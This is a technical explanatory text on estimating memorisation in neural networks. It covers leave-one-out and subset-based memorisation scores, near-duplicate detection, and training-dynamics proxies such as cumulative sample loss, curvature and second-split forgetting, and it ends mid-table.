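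One could test the condition directly by collecting new penguin photographs. If networks trained with the one penguin photograph always label it "bird", and label new penguins "bird" 70% of the time, then $\lambda_1$ is at most 0.7. Comparing them with networks that never trained on a penguin would show whether the photograph helped. If those networks label the new penguins "bird" only 12% of the time, the first group learned something about penguins in general from the single photograph. If they also label them "bird" 70% of the time, the coupling is just as strong but the photograph contributed nothing.

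An example from a rare class is not necessarily atypical within that class. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, separate rare classes, atypical examples within a class, and noise, and criticise existing work for confusing atypical examples with noise. If a training set had only 20 aeroplanes, aeroplanes would be a rare class, but a network could still easily predict the label of one after learning from the other 19.

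### Unique examples that a model can still predict

A singleton by Feldman's definition can still be predictable, like the heron, because the model allows similar subpopulations to share a label.

An example can also be a new combination of familiar parts. Zhou and colleagues ran their linear model on 1,000 examples with about five features each, out of 10,000 possible features. Many combinations in such data will occur only once, but those made up of common features are still predictable. For low loss to be evidence of memorisation here, the example must contain a rare feature. Comparing whole examples would not show whether it does, because the nearest match might share only two or three features with it.

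Templates have the same effect in text. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) mentions a series of Wikipedia articles about French communes that are almost identical apart from the commune's name and a few attributes. Each article is unique, yet a model trained on the others could predict most of its words.

### Searching for near copies

The simplest search is for exact copies. A program computes a hash, a short fingerprint, for each file or document and looks for fingerprints that occur more than once. Changing one character or saving an image in another format changes the fingerprint, so this method misses many duplicates. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports 5.81% duplicates by exact matching and 31.32% by fuzzy matching in 13,197 prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

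Fuzzy matching breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words and computes the Jaccard similarity of two documents, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. A 100-word text has 98 runs of three words. Replacing one word changes three of them, so replacing four words in different places changes 12. The similarity is then 86/110, or 0.78, just below the common cut-off of 0.8.

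Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so most systems use MinHash. The pipeline for *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a collection of Somali web pages, is typical. It applies 64 hash functions to each document's three-word runs and keeps the smallest value for each function. For any one function, the chance that two documents have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard similarity. The pipeline divides the 64 values into 16 bands of four and calculates the exact similarity only for pairs that match on all four values in at least one band. A pair with similarity $s$ meets this condition with probability $1 - (1 - s^4)^{16}$.

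*Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), a collection of mathematical web pages, also aims for a cut-off of 0.8 but uses 20 bands of 13 values. The two settings give quite different chances of flagging a pair:

| Jaccard similarity of the pair | 16 bands of 4 | 20 bands of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.002 |
| 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.9998 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.997 |

The second setting misses nearly a third of pairs right at the cut-off. That is acceptable for cleaning a dataset, where the goal is to remove most of the repetition with little computation, but calling a particular document a singleton requires a more thorough search.

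Published removal rates can understate how many documents had near copies. The *SomaliWeb v1* pipeline removed 10.6% of its documents as near copies, but 18.2% of all documents had a near copy in the original data. The removal rate is lower because the pipeline kept one document from each group of near copies.

Comparing whole documents misses passages that different documents share. If a 10,000-word page quotes a 100-word text in full, their Jaccard similarity is only about 0.01. A better measure is containment, the share of the short text's runs that occur in the long one, which here is 100%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a check for test questions, which removes any training document that contains at least 30% of a question's distinct 13-token runs. For ordinary duplicates, the report's pipeline uses hashing, then MinHash, then edit distance (the fewest insertions,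 deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other), but it skips edit distance for some very long or repetitive documents.

Shilov and colleagues looked for what remains after this kind of cleaning in SlimPajama, a dataset of 627 billion tokens. Its makers had already removed near-identical documents, which made up 49.6% of the original bytes. The team chose 100 sequences that each still occurred about 1,000 times. Extrapolating from 5% of the data, they estimated that each sequence also had about 4,000 near copies within an edit distance of 14. Removing every text that shared an exact run of 50 tokens with the sequence would still leave about 2,500 near copies within a distance of 20. The team doesn't expect randomly chosen sequences to have many near copies, so we can't use these figures to estimate how many examples that seem to occur only once have near copies. *Mosaic Memory*,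 an earlier paper (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), found that almost 30% of the repeated sequences in the Pile had another version with at most four tokens replaced. This suggests that counts of exact copies are often too low, but it also concerns only text that was already repeated.

Near copies have a large effect on what a model learns. In the 2026 study, Shilov and colleagues added made-up 100-token passages and altered copies of them to the training data of four small language models, then measured how easily a test could tell that a model had trained on the original. A copy with ten tokens replaced had 60–65% of the effect of an exact copy, and one with 50 replaced had 13–19%. On WildChat, *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that counts of exact and near copies predicted which sequences a model would memorise better than loss did. Given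 a random memorised sequence and a random other sequence, the counts ranked the memorised one higher 96% of the time, against 79% for loss.

Fuzzy matching only finds texts that share wording, so it can miss a paraphrase or a translation. *FOLD* (2026), a system for fuzzy matching on very large datasets, describes its targets as "syntactic near-duplicates". This may not matter much for word-for-word memorisation, since Shilov and colleagues found that paraphrases had only 13–34% of the effect of exact copies, and more when they shared more wording with the original. It matters more when testing whether the model memorised a fact, because a model can learn someone's date of birth just as well from a paraphrase that gives it.

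To find examples with similar content, researchers compare representations, the lists of numbers that a trained network computes from an image or text. *Nemotron-CC-Math* uses this method to find leaked test questions and removes documents whose cosine similarity to a question or answer (a measure of how closely the two lists point in the same direction) is above 0.9. This removed less than 0.002% of documents from data that was mostly already clean. The method can find the second ostrich, but it can miss a single sentence that a long document shares with another text, because one list of numbers represents the whole document. It can also treat two arithmetic problems as near-duplicates when they look alike but have different answers. A network that memorised the ostrich may, as a result, represent it as unlike anything else, so the representation should come from a network that never trained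 on it.

### A checklist for reporting

- Give the loss of the example itself, the probability it corresponds to, and the loss function and units.
- State which checkpoint the loss comes from, how long before it the model last trained on the example, and whether dropout, augmentation and label smoothing were off.
- Report the number of seeds and the spread between them.
- Set the threshold for "near zero" before looking at the results, and estimate how low the loss could go without memorisation.
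- Say what occurs only once: the file, the wording, a feature or a subpopulation.
- List the searches for near copies with their cut-offs, and show the closest matches that fell just short.
- Check whether the label is correct.

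## Estimating how the model would do without the example

The second term of the memorisation score is how often networks trained without the example label it correctly. Measuring this directly means deleting the example, retraining, and checking which label the new networks give it. This is practical for one photograph but not for every photograph in a dataset.

### The cost of leaving out one example at a time

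Suppose we delete the ostrich photograph and train $k$ networks from different random starts. The share that answer "bird" when shown the photograph has a standard error of at most $0.5/\sqrt{k}$, so a standard error of 0.1 takes up to 25 runs and 0.05 takes up to 100. In general, a standard error of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ runs. These networks all trained on the heron photograph, so estimating how the model would do without it takes a new set of runs. Doing this for $n$ examples takes on the order of $n/\sigma^2$ runs in total.

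At 25 runs per image, the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100 would require 1.25 million runs. Feldman and Zhang trained ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-100 in about four hours on one graphics card. At that speed, 1.25 million runs would take one card about 570 years.

### Using each network for every example

A network trained on a random 70% of the bird, dog and aeroplane photographs leaves out 300 of them at once, so it provides held-out predictions for all 300. Feldman and Zhang built their estimator on this idea:

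1. Draw a random 70% of the training set and train a network on it from scratch.
2. Run every training example through the network, including the ones it left out, and record whether its answer matches the label.
3. Repeat with a new random subset each time, until there are $t$ networks.
4. For each example, divide the networks into those that trained on it and those that did not.
5. Subtract the accuracy of the second group on that example from the accuracy of the first.

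If $I_k$ is the subset for network $h_k$, the estimate for example $i$ is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{mem}}_i = \Pr_k[h_k(x_i) = y_i \mid i \in I_k] \; - \; \Pr_k[h_k(x_i) = y_i \mid i \notin I_k]$$

where each probability is simply a share of the trained networks. Here is an invented case with ten networks and two photographs, both of which have the label "bird":

| Network | Trained on the ostrich? | Answer for the ostrich | Trained on the heron? | Answer for the heron |
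|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Bird | Yes | Bird |
| 2 | Yes | Bird | No | Bird |
| 3 | No | Dog | Yes | Bird |
| 4 | Yes | Bird | Yes | Bird |
| 5 | Yes | Bird | Yes | Bird |
| 6 | No | Dog | No | Bird |
| 7 | Yes | Bird | Yes | Bird |
| 8 | Yes | Bird | No | Bird |
| 9 | No | Bird | Yes | Bird |
| 10 | Yes | Bird | Yes | Bird |

All seven networks trained on the ostrich get it right, and so does one of the three trained without it, so the estimate is 7/7 − 1/3 = 0.67. All ten networks get the heron right, so its estimate is 7/7 − 3/3 = 0. The true scores assumed earlier were 0.90 and 0.20, so both estimates are off by about 0.2. Errors of this size are normal when only three networks are trained without the example.

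### How many networks are enough

Feldman and Zhang prove a bound on the error. Let $p$ be the smaller of the share of examples in each subset and the share left out, which is 0.3 for 70% subsets. Then the expected squared error of each estimate is at most

$$\frac{1}{pt} + \frac{1}{(1-p)t} + \frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}$$

The number of examples doesn't appear in this formula, so $t$ networks give the same guarantee for a thousand photographs as for a million. The last term accounts for the chance that too few networks include or exclude a particular example.

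The bound is conservative. If every network trained on an example gets it right, all the noise comes from the half trained without it, and the standard error is at most 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of networks in that half. The table compares this figure with the square root of the bound.

| Networks trained | Networks without a given example | Error according to the bound | Largest standard error for a fitted example |
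|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | about 1,200 | 0.03 | 0.014 |
| 2,000 | about 600 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| 400 | about 120 | 0.11 | 0.046 |
| 100 | about 30 | 0.35 | 0.091 |

Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. Training the CIFAR-100 networks alone took about 16,000 hours on one GPU, or a little under two years. This is still a lot of computation, but it is roughly 300 times less than leaving out one image at a time would require.

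The choice of 70% is a compromise. Larger subsets make the networks more like one trained on the full dataset, but fewer of them leave out any given example. With 99% subsets, only about 40 of 4,000 networks would be trained without the ostrich.

### What the scores look like

These runs produced the shares of memorised images mentioned earlier, about 32% on ImageNet and 36% on CIFAR-100. MNIST had few such images. Most scores on CIFAR-100 lie near 0 or near 1, and *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* found the same two clusters when it recomputed the scores with a different architecture.

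Feldman and Zhang also inspected the images and found that many with memorisation scores near 0 were clearly typical of their class. Those with scores near 1 were a mixture of atypical, highly ambiguous and mislabelled images, so someone still has to look at a high-scoring image to tell whether it is atypical or mislabelled.

Average scores vary just as widely between datasets. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) uses the same method with 100 networks per estimate and reports averages of 0.01 for MNIST, 0.08 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 0.23 for CIFAR-10. A hundred networks give a poor estimate for any single image, but much of the noise cancels in an average over tens of thousands of images.

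By Feldman's lemma, each score is the held-out error minus the training error, so the average score over the training set estimates the generalisation gap. An average of 0.23 could mean that networks memorise 23% of the images completely and the rest not at all, or that every image has a score of 0.23. You need the individual scores to tell these cases apart.

### Why retraining only the last layer fails

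Feldman and Zhang tried a shortcut that made each training run 720 times faster. They trained one ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100 and, for each image, saved the representation that the network passes to its last layer. Then, for each of 4,000 random subsets, they trained only a new last layer on the saved representations. This seemed reasonable because the last layer has more than 200,000 parameters, which could in principle be enough to memorise many labels.

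Retraining only the last layer gave just 38 images with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 from retraining the whole network. The test accuracies help to explain the difference. Networks trained from scratch on 70% of the data reached 72.3%, while those with a new last layer reached 75.8%, almost the same as the 75.9% of the original network trained on everything. The new last layers still benefited from the held-out images because the earlier layers had been trained on them.

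The original network had trained on every image with its label, and so had learned to represent atypical images similarly to others of the same class. A new last layer could then classify the ostrich correctly without training on it, because the ostrich's representation already resembled that of a bird. A held-out test is valid only if the example is absent from every stage of training. Fine-tuning a pretrained network without a certain photograph would have the same problem if the photograph was in the pretraining data.

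### The consistency score

*Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) measures only how well networks label examples left out of training. An example's consistency profile is the probability that a network labels it correctly after training on $n$ other examples, measured at several values of $n$. At any one $n$, this probability is the second term of the memorisation score, so for an example that networks always fit when they train on it, the score is 1 minus the consistency.

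Estimating the full profile directly for CIFAR-10 would take more than two trillion training runs. Jiang and colleagues instead trained 2,000 networks at each of several subset sizes between 10% and 90% of the dataset, and tested each network on all the examples left out of its training subset. Averaging an example's profile over these sizes gives its consistency score, or C-score. For ImageNet they used only 70% subsets, to save computing time.

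The profile shows how much an example's memorisation score depends on the amount of other data. With 10% of the photographs, a network would train on about nine ducks and might label the heron correctly 30% of the time. With 90%, it would train on about 81 ducks and might be right 80% of the time. If both networks fit the heron when they train on it, its memorisation score is 0.7 in the small dataset and 0.2 in the large one. The C-score averages accuracy across dataset sizes, so subtracting it from 1 doesn't give the memorisation score for the full dataset.

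More training data doesn't help with every example. Networks trained on 90% of the data were still unlikely to classify the lowest-ranked images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 correctly, and in some cases did worse than random guessing. Jiang and colleagues classed these images as possibly mislabelled, ambiguous or atypical, such as a burning "forest" and a fallen "bottle". For ambiguous images, more data made the networks more confident in the wrong answer. They compare this to children who say "goed" instead of "went" after learning the regular past tense.

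### Larger networks with the same training error

Since the score depends on what a network can work out from the other examples, it should also depend on the network. Lukasik and colleagues tested this by applying the estimator to classifiers of different sizes, with 400 random 70% subsets for each setting. On CIFAR-100 they used seven networks from the ResNet family, with 8 to 110 layers. The networks' overall accuracies were:

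| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 66% | 57% |
| ResNet-14 | 82% | 65% |
| ResNet-20 | 90% | 67% |
| ResNet-32 | 98% | 69% |
| ResNet-44 | 100% | 71% |
| ResNet-56 | 100% | 71% |
| ResNet-110 | 100% | 73% |

The average memorisation score rose with depth up to ResNet-20, because accuracy on the images in each subset grew faster than accuracy on the images left out. It then fell slightly, as described earlier. In the table, the gap between training and test accuracy is widest a little later, between ResNet-32 and ResNet-56. This difference may arise because the scores come from 70% subsets, which are easier to fit completely than the full dataset.

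The fall in the average hides changes in both directions. As depth increased, more images had scores near 0, but more also had scores near 1. The paper lists the predictions of ResNet-20 and ResNet-110 for some of the images whose scores changed most. Both networks fit these images when they train on them, so the predictions presumably come from networks that left them out. On that reading, the memorisation score is 1 minus the probability on the label:

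| Label of the image | Probability on the label, ResNet-20 | Probability on the label, ResNet-110 | Implied change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.64 to 0.06 |
| Squirrel | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.64 to 0.09 |
| Willow tree | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.26 to 0.80 |
| Telephone | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.50 to 0.91 |

The lion is a hard picture with a correct label, and the deeper network can learn to recognise it from other pictures of lions. The willow is ambiguous. ResNet-110 gives "forest" a probability of 0.75, which is arguably also right, so it has to memorise "willow tree" to match the dataset. All the networks have zero error on all four images after training on them, but the amount of memorisation ranges from almost none to almost complete. This amount can change with a deeper network, even for the same image in the same dataset.

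Lukasik and colleagues use a small artificial dataset to illustrate why depth might reduce memorisation. Points of one class form a ring, and points of the other class form a larger ring around it, plus a few outliers in the middle. When they left out one outlier, a network with a single hidden layer tended to draw separate regions around the remaining outliers, so the missing point fell outside those regions. A network with four hidden layers drew one connected region that usually included the missing point, which made that point easier for the deeper network to predict.

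These results don't show that larger networks always memorise less. On ImageNet, where training accuracy stayed well short of 100%, the average score rose with network size. On CIFAR-100, if changes smaller than 0.1 count as no change, the scores of about 40% of images stayed the same across the seven networks, 30% rose, 19% rose and then fell, and 11% fell. Some of these changes are probably noise, because with 400 subsets, chance alone can easily move the difference between two scores by 0.06. Some of the rising scores must also come from images that the smallest networks failed to fit.

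### What the estimate can miss

The networks used for an estimate train on less data than the network being studied. On CIFAR-100, training on 70% subsets lowered test accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, so the scores are probably too high by about 0.04 on average. The error can be much larger for an example with only a few similar training examples, since a random subset may leave them all out.

This partly helps with near copies. In the earlier example of two almost identical ostrich photographs, deleting only one gives a score of 0. With 70% subsets, the second photograph is also missing from about 30% of the networks that lack the first. If networks trained on neither photograph get them right 10% of the time, the held-out accuracy is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73 and the score is 0.27. This passes the threshold of 0.25 but is far below the 0.90 that removing both would give. With three near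 copies, the score drops to 0.08.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with a loss-based score in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a language model on random halves of a set of questions and answers. Some records were unique, while others came in groups of five whose answers differed by a word or so. The score averaged 0.50 for grouped records and 1.41 for unique ones. But when the team fine-tuned a model and gave it only the question, it reproduced the answers of grouped records more closely, averaging 0.36 on a standard measure of text overlap, compared with 0.07 for unique records. The records that the model reproduced best would therefore appear to be the least memorised if judged by the score alone.

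The same set of networks can reveal the problem if one calculates, for each example, how much training on every other example lowers its loss. Meeus and colleagues did this for 1,000 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They found an image whose loss fell by 0.6680 when it was in the training set and by 0.6681 when one other image was. The second image was a near copy of the first. When an example has a high score and no other example has a similar effect on its loss, an undetected near copy is unlikely.

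When examples come in known groups, leaving out the whole group is simpler. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) trained 200 models per dataset on random subsets. For each patient, it compared about 100 models that had trained on that patient's earlier data with about 100 that had not. It also repeated the comparison after splitting the same models at random, which shows how large a difference chance alone would produce. This control needs no extra training and would be worth adding to any use of the estimator.

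Scores also depend on the architecture, as the lion and willow examples show. Feldman and Zhang compared ResNet-50 with three other architectures on CIFAR-100 and found that the sets of memorised images overlapped strongly, with larger differences where the architectures' accuracies differed more. Two independent sets of 2,000 ResNet-50 networks gave almost the same scores, so noise isn't the main reason for the differences between architectures. Feldman and Zhang have published their scores for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and later work such as *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) uses them to test measures that need less compute. The published scores describe ResNet-50 under one training procedure, so someone with a different network can't use them to look up exactly what it memorised.

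### Cheaper versions

Researchers who can't train hundreds of models sometimes leave out a fixed block of examples. *Memorization in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. Two models share 80% of the training nodes. The first also trains on the 10% being tested for memorisation, and the second on a different 10%, so both have the same amount of data. With one run of each model, comparing the predicted labels gives each node a result of −1, 0 or 1. That is enough for an average over many nodes but gives little information about any single node.

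In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) used a block of hard examples. They trained ResNet-50 to detect tumours in small image tiles of prostate tissue, using either infrared images or ordinary photographs of the same tissue after staining. The infrared images contain more chemical information, but the networks trained on them did worse on new patients, with 76.4% test accuracy against 83.9%. They also had a wider generalisation gap, 11.2 points against 6.2.

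To see whether memorisation was the cause, the team ranked the training tiles by difficulty, removed the hardest 5% and retrained, repeating this over 15 different splits of the patients. They estimated memorisation from the drop in accuracy on the removed tiles. This drop was 4.9 points larger for the stained-image networks, even though they had the narrower gap. Removing the hard tiles also raised the infrared networks' test accuracy by 2.36 points. Oh and colleagues conclude that the infrared networks relied more on misleading patterns shared by many training tiles and less on memorising individual tiles.

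Their explanation fits the way they divided the data. If a misleading pattern runs through many tiles from the training patients, a network can use it to predict a tile it never trained on, so the tile's memorisation score stays low. The pattern fails only on new patients. But the measurement is cruder than the full estimator. Because the hard tiles are removed together, the network can't learn from some of them how to predict the others, which can make each one look more memorised than it is. Training also stopped well before the loss reached zero, and the networks still got many of the hard tiles wrong after training on them, so there was less memorisation to find.

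## What the loss during training adds to the final loss

Estimating held-out error takes hundreds of training runs, and most researchers have only one. But a single run provides more than a final loss, because training involves calculating a loss on every photograph in every epoch. Two photographs' losses can change very differently during training and still both end near zero. How a photograph's loss changes is some evidence of how well the network would have done on that photograph without training on it.

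### Why networks fit predictable examples first

An update that lowers the loss on one photograph of a duck usually lowers it on the other 89 as well, and probably on the heron. Examples that agree with each other need similar changes to the parameters, so their updates add up, which is why Jiang and colleagues expect networks to learn regular examples early. No other photograph helps with the ostrich, so the network has to fit it through the ostrich's own updates, once per epoch, while updates from photographs of dogs may be raising its loss.

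They checked this on CIFAR-10 by grouping the training images by C-score, their measure of held-out accuracy, and following each group through training. The network learned groups with higher C-scores faster. They point out that this result was not guaranteed, because the C-score comes from networks that left the image out, while learning speed comes from a network that trained on it. The two are probably linked because, until a network has fitted the ostrich's own label, its answer for the ostrich depends mostly on the other photographs, so the ostrich's early loss is a rough substitute for a held-out loss.

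The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, also affects how the loss changes during training. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and a large learning rate, the network early in training barely learned the images with the lowest C-scores. With Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, it learned all the C-score groups at more similar speeds, so loss curves from Adam are probably less informative about individual examples.

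### Cumulative sample loss

Here are two invented loss curves. Epoch 0 is the untrained network, which gives each of the three labels a probability of one third and so has a loss of 1.10.

| Epoch | Heron | Ostrich |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
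| 9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sum | 2.18 | 9.53 |

The training set contains only one photograph of a heron and one of an ostrich, and both end with a loss of 0.01. The network learned from the ducks to classify the heron as a bird within a few epochs, but at epoch 2 it gave the ostrich only a 14% chance of being a bird. Summed over training, the ostrich's loss is more than four times the heron's.

Ravikumar and colleagues call this sum the cumulative sample loss, or CSL:

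$$\mathrm{CSL}(z_i) = \sum_{t=0}^{T_{\max}-1} \ell(w_t, z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is an example with its label, $w_t$ the network's weights at step $t$, and $\ell$ the loss. They prefer to sum the loss rather than record the epoch at which it crosses some threshold, because a sum smooths out fluctuations between epochs.

A high cumulative loss suggests memorisation, and a low one suggests that the network could have predicted the example without training on it. This is easy to get backwards, because people usually infer memorisation from a low final loss. A high cumulative loss isn't enough on its own, though. An example that the network never fits has the highest cumulative loss of all, but by Feldman's lemma its memorisation score can't be above zero. The sign to look for is therefore a high cumulative loss with a final loss near zero.

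The sum depends on how long training lasts. Another 100 epochs at a loss of 0.01 would add 1 to both totals without changing how much the network memorised, so cumulative losses are comparable only within one run or between runs with the same settings.

### How much the theory proves

Ravikumar and colleagues link cumulative loss to memorisation through learning time. They define it using the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which measures how much the loss would change if the pixels changed slightly. The learning time of an example is the first step at which the average squared size of this gradient, over all steps so far, is at or below a threshold $\tau$:

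$$T_{z_i} = \min\Big\{T : \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert \nabla_{x_i} \ell(w_t) \rVert_2^2 \le \tau \Big\}$$

They derive one bound on the average memorisation score of a group of examples from its average learning time, and another on learning time from cumulative loss. Together these give

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{mem}] \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CSL}] - \xi + \beta}{L}$$

The main assumptions are:

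- The loss lies between 0 and $L$. (Cross-entropy has no upper limit, but they give a version for it with $L = 1$.)
- The gradient changes smoothly as the weights change.
- The gradient from a small batch equals the full gradient on average, and its size and variance are limited.
- Removing any one training example changes the loss by at most $\beta$.

This bound is much weaker than it looks. The offset $\xi$ is the average of the same sum of losses started one step later, so subtracting it leaves only the first loss minus the last. For both the heron and the ostrich, that is 1.10 − 0.01 = 1.09, regardless of the losses in between. To compare groups, Ravikumar and colleagues use the smallest offset for all of them. With $L = 1$ and $\beta$ ignored, this gives limits of 1.09 for the heron and 8.44 for the ostrich. Neither limit is informative, because a memorisation score can't exceed 1.

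The assumption about $\beta$ is also a problem, because $\beta$ can't be small in a dataset with strongly memorised examples. If networks trained without the ostrich photograph give "bird" a probability of 0.1, removing the photograph raises its loss from 0.01 to 2.3. Ravikumar and colleagues offer a version without $\beta$, which assumes that networks trained without an example do at least as well on it, on average, as untrained ones. This is reasonable for typical photographs but false for a group of ostriches or mislabelled dogs, on which trained networks are confidently wrong. The case for cumulative loss therefore depends on experiments.

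### Other measures from the same run

Suppose that over 12 epochs a network gets a photograph wrong three times, right twice, wrong once, right twice, wrong once and then right three times. Ravikumar and colleagues use this sequence to illustrate a simpler definition of learning time, the first epoch with a correct answer, which here is epoch 3, counting from 0. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the epoch from which the answer stays correct, which here is epoch 9. The choice matters. When each team used its own definition to find wrong labels on CIFAR-10, the first correct epoch did no better than chance, while the epoch from which answers stay correct did moderately well.

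An example's forgetting count is the number of times during training that the network goes from classifying it correctly to classifying it incorrectly. A high count suggests that the example is hard, but a network can't forget an example it hasn't yet learned. Maini and colleagues suspect that mislabelled examples often have low counts because networks learn them so late.

Jiang and colleagues averaged the model's probability for the correct label from the start of training onwards. On CIFAR-10, this average's rank correlation with the C-score peaked at about 0.9. A low average suggests memorisation. For the invented curves above, the average is 0.84 for the heron and 0.50 for the ostrich. Despite its name, the "cumulative binary training loss" listed by Li and colleagues has a formula that counts correct answers, so a low value again suggests memorisation.

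Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measure how sharply the loss bends around a photograph. They add or subtract a tiny amount $h$ at random for every pixel and calculate how much the gradient changes:

$$\mathrm{Curv}(x) = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big\lVert \frac{\partial\,[L_t(x + h v_i) - L_t(x)]}{\partial x} \Big\rVert_2^2$$

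Each $v_i$ is a random pattern of +1s and −1s, $n$ is the number of patterns and $T$ the number of epochs. High curvature suggests memorisation. On CIFAR-100 the average curvature of the training images rose until about epoch 20 and then fell, because cross-entropy training keeps making a network more confident after its answers are right, and small changes to the pixels then have little effect. Curvature measured only at the end therefore misses much of the difference between images, just as the final loss does. (*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* applies curvature to image generators.)

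### Agreement with memorisation scores

Ravikumar and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet, then compared several measures with the scores Feldman and Zhang published. The table gives Pearson correlations over all training images. Loss sensitivity is how much the loss responds to small changes in the pixels.

| Measure | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 0.17 | 0.50 |
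| Forgetting count | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Curvature | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Loss sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Cumulative loss | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The correlations for final loss are positive, so images with a lower final loss tended, if anything, to be less memorised. If a very low final loss were a sign of memorisation, the correlations would be negative. Cumulative loss correlates far more strongly with the memorisation scores on CIFAR-100, although a correlation of 0.79 still leaves about 38% of the variation in the scores unexplained.

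The paper emphasises the cosine similarity between cumulative loss and memorisation scores, which is 0.87 on CIFAR-100 and 0.79 on ImageNet. This measure can be high even for lists of positive numbers that are barely related. If every image has a memorisation score near 1, a proxy that gives them all the same value has a cosine similarity near 1 with the scores but doesn't distinguish between the images. Among the 50,000 most memorised ImageNet images, the cosine similarity was 0.94 but the correlation was only 0.21. So cumulative loss is much better at separating memorised images from the rest than at ranking the memorised ones.

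The results also vary with the set-up. In an appendix, the cosine similarity on CIFAR-100 is between 0.61 and 0.73 for three architectures, including an Inception network, the type that reached 0.87 in the main comparison.

Cumulative loss needs no computation beyond an ordinary training run, whereas curvature takes about 4 to 14 times as much computation as one run. Feldman and Zhang's scores for CIFAR-100 took 4,000 runs. For cumulative loss, the training software only has to store each example's loss instead of the batch average. These logged losses are a poor measure of final loss, but their inaccuracy should matter less in a sum over 200 epochs.

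### Wrong labels and duplicate images

Ravikumar and colleagues tested whether cumulative loss can identify mislabelled images. They gave random wrong labels to between 1% and 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then ranked all the images by cumulative loss. They measured the ranking by its AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen mislabelled image ranks above a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. They report an AUROC of at least 0.98 on both datasets at every noise level, higher than for any other method they tried.

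An AUROC of 0.9845 can still leave doubt about whether a single image is mislabelled. With 1% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, 500 images are mislabelled and 49,500 are not. At that AUROC, a mislabelled image has, on average, about 770 correctly labelled ones ranked above it. Many of those are probably atypical images that the network also had to memorise.

Rankings of the methods also differ between papers. With 10% wrong labels on CIFAR-100, curvature had an AUROC of 0.843 in Garg and colleagues' experiments and 0.989 in Ravikumar and colleagues'. Second-split forgetting, the method described next, beat curvature in the earlier paper and lost to it in the later one.

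Ravikumar and colleagues also added 250 duplicate images and detected them with an AUROC of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on CIFAR-100. In the original CIFAR-100, the images with the highest cumulative loss include copies of one picture labelled "crab" and "spider". Such pairs have a high loss because their labels conflict, so training on each copy raises the loss on the other. Garg and colleagues note that their method misses duplicates with the same label because they lack this conflict, and cumulative loss should miss them too. The two nearly identical ostriches would lower each other's loss, so finding pairs like them still requires a search for near copies.

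In one of Garg and colleagues' experiments, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature were duplicates with conflicting labels. They say the published memorisation scores miss these images, possibly because the networks used to compute the scores did not train long enough to fit both labels.

### Second-split forgetting

Cumulative loss is high for both the ostrich and the dog with the label "aeroplane", and so is the memorisation score. Maini and colleagues try to tell such examples apart by training the network further on different data:

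1. Split the training set at random into halves A and B.
2. Train a network on A until it gets every label in A right.
3. Continue training the same network on B alone, and test it on A after every epoch.
4. For each example in A, record the epoch after which the network never gets it right again. This is its second-split forgetting time.

Suppose the ostrich and the mislabelled dog are both in A. At the end of step 2 the network fits both, so we can't tell them apart by their final loss. B contains many dogs labelled "dog", and training on them soon pulls the network's answer for the mislabelled dog back to "dog". B contains nothing like an ostrich, so nothing in particular changes the answer for that photograph, and the network should forget it slowly if at all.

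Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model with many more dimensions than examples. They assume that the groups of examples have unrelated features and that B contains no rare or mislabelled examples. Partway through training on B, the model has forgotten the mislabelled example but still gets the rare one right. If training on B continues forever, the model forgets both. Their simulations with artificial data had the same pattern.

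They also tested how well several measures find wrong labels in real images, after mislabelling 10% of each dataset:

| Measure | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting count | 0.58 | 0.30 |
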